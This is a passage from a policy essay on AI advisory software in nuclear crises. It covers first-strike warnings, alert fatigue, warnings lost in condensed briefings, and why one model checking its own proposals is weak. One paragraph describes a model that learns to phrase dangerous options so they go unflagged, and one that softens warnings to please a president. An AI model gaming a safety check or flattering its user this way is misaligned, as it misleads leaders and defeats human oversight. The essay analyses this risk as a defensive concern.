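SIPRI and Horowitz describe these commitments as being about human control, and neither mentions a promise to check how advice would change an adversary's incentives. The American wording comes closest, because it covers the information that reaches the president as well as the order to launch. But it applies only to decisions about using nuclear weapons, and the missiles aimed at the radars are conventional. A president could accept a machine's recommendation to strike the radars and keep all these commitments, since a human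 chose the option and no nuclear weapon was involved.

SIPRI's paper is about this gap. It argues that AI in conventional operations can raise the risk of nuclear war because conventional and nuclear forces share satellites, command links and launchers. AI can also make an attack on these shared systems look more likely to succeed, to both attacker and victim. An AI Frontiers commentary, *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), similarly argues that researchers and policymakers fixate on AI launching nuclear weapons and neglect more realistic threats.

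A government could promise to screen its crisis options for their effect on the adversary, but the adversary would find this as hard to verify as Schelling's warning standards. Horowitz suggests smaller steps for military AI in general, such as an agreement to share information about accidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Such an agreement would help the first-strike test indirectly, because an adversary who knows that a move was an accident has less reason to see it as preparation for an attack.

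### Too many warnings

Suppose an adviser ranks ten options every morning and evening of a two-week crisis, and six of them are flagged each time. The leader would see 168 flags. He would ignore many of them, if only because he had to act, and almost certainly nothing terrible would happen. After a while he might stop reading them.

That would be a mistake, because harmless outcomes are weak evidence about a rare danger. Under the earlier supposition, a flagged option leads to a nuclear first strike once in 1,000 times and an unflagged one once in 100,000. Suppose a president starts out 50 percent confident that the software can tell the two groups apart, and that if it can't, flagged options are no more dangerous than the others. If he then ignores 20 flags without harm, his confidence should fall only to about 49.5 percent by Bayes' rule. A tired president is unlikely to do this calculation,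 and his experience will feel like proof that the flags mean nothing.

Obeying the warnings doesn't restore his confidence in them either. If he leaves the radars alone and no war follows, he can't tell whether the warning prevented one or was unnecessary. So he will remember many times when he ignored a warning and nothing bad happened, but no clear case of a warning that was right.

A developer can reserve interruptions for options that use up a large share of the remaining margin, and list the smaller effects in a table. That would cut the number of warnings sharply, but it would bring back the problem of small moves that add up. A single daily figure for how much margin the home side has already used would cover this.

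### The warning that drops out of the briefing

A president will probably not read the software's output himself. An analyst reads it, a staff officer shortens it, a general approves it and the national security adviser presents it. If each of the four passes on the warning 90 percent of the time, it reaches the president 66 percent of the time, and at 80 percent each, that falls to 41 percent.

Someone who has to describe the radar strike in one line will keep the target, the number of missiles and the expected deaths, because these are short and definite. The warning that the adversary may become less sure its weapons would survive is the easiest part to cut, because it is long and uncertain. The president can then apply a size test but not the first-strike test. A language model asked to shorten the briefing could make the same cut.

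Developers can make this less likely by putting the warning in the name of the option, for example "strike on radars that warn of nuclear attack", so that anyone who mentions the option repeats the warning. Someone must also be able to explain the warning. In Wehsener's exercise, AI researchers used "explainability" for technical methods of showing how a model works, while officials meant that an expert could tell them how the model had reached its answer. A leader who asks why the software flagged the radar strike will want the second kind of answer. Wehsener and colleagues list human briefing of some AI outputs as a measure states might agree on. A briefer could give that explanation, but would also be one more person who might leave the warning out.

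### When one model proposes and judges

The cheapest design would have one language model both propose options and score them. Suppose the model misses, in 20 percent of cases, that a target also serves the adversary's nuclear forces. If it proposes the radar strike because it misclassifies the radars as ordinary air defence, it will probably repeat the mistake when it scores the proposal, so the check would catch few of these errors. A separate checker with the same error rate but independent mistakes would miss only a fifth of them, so the error would get through in 4 percent of cases instead of nearly 20 percent.

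An independent checker is hard to get, because even models from different companies learn from much of the same writing. Johnson warns that agreement between AI systems may reflect their similarity rather than confirm that they are right. Asking the same model again doesn't solve the problem, because its answers can vary and still share an assumption. A checker would be more independent if it worked from a list of dual-use targets that human specialists had prepared before the crisis.

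Training can also weaken the check. If a developer rewards a model when leaders adopt its options, and leaders avoid flagged options, the model may learn to describe dangerous options in ways that keep them from being flagged. Language models also tend to agree with their users. A model told that the president favours the radar strike may give him a milder warning than it otherwise would, so the checker should not be told his preference.

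In Wehsener's exercise, the technical players preferred to treat an algorithm's output as an idea for people to verify, and thought it riskier to use an algorithm to confirm an idea. The first-strike test fits this preference only if staff treat a flag as a reason to investigate. If they take the lack of a flag as confirmation that an option is safe, they are using the software in the way those players considered riskier.

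### Minutes

Suppose a staff needs 20 minutes to review a score and argue about the largest guess in it. That delay hardly matters for a radar strike that planners have been preparing for two days, but it is too long if an alarm leaves ten minutes to respond. The staff can do most of the work earlier, because the adversary's payoffs depend mainly on forces and targets, which change more slowly than its fear of attack. They could score the standard options in peacetime and update only the adversary's estimate of how likely an attack is during the crisis. A prepared score would still be out of date if the adversary had just moved its submarines or lost a command post.

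A leader's own side can make a decision feel urgent when the adversary has set no time limit, for example through an aircraft schedule, a promised news conference or an adviser's remark that an opportunity is about to pass. Software that offers new options every few minutes can have the same effect. SIPRI expects AI to speed up military decisions, which increases the chance of error, especially for countries that keep missiles ready to launch on warning. Participants in Wehsener's project wanted AI in nuclear command to give leaders more time instead, so they could look for false alarms and deception.

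When a flag appears matters as much as the length of the check. If the staff have prepared only the radar strike, a flag at the final meeting leaves the president to choose between that strike and doing nothing, with the aircraft already fuelled. At the start of planning, the staff could respond to the same flag with an hour's work on another route for the aircraft or another way to protect them. The players who doubted DialY suggested something similar when they said it would be more useful if it offered options for reducing risk.
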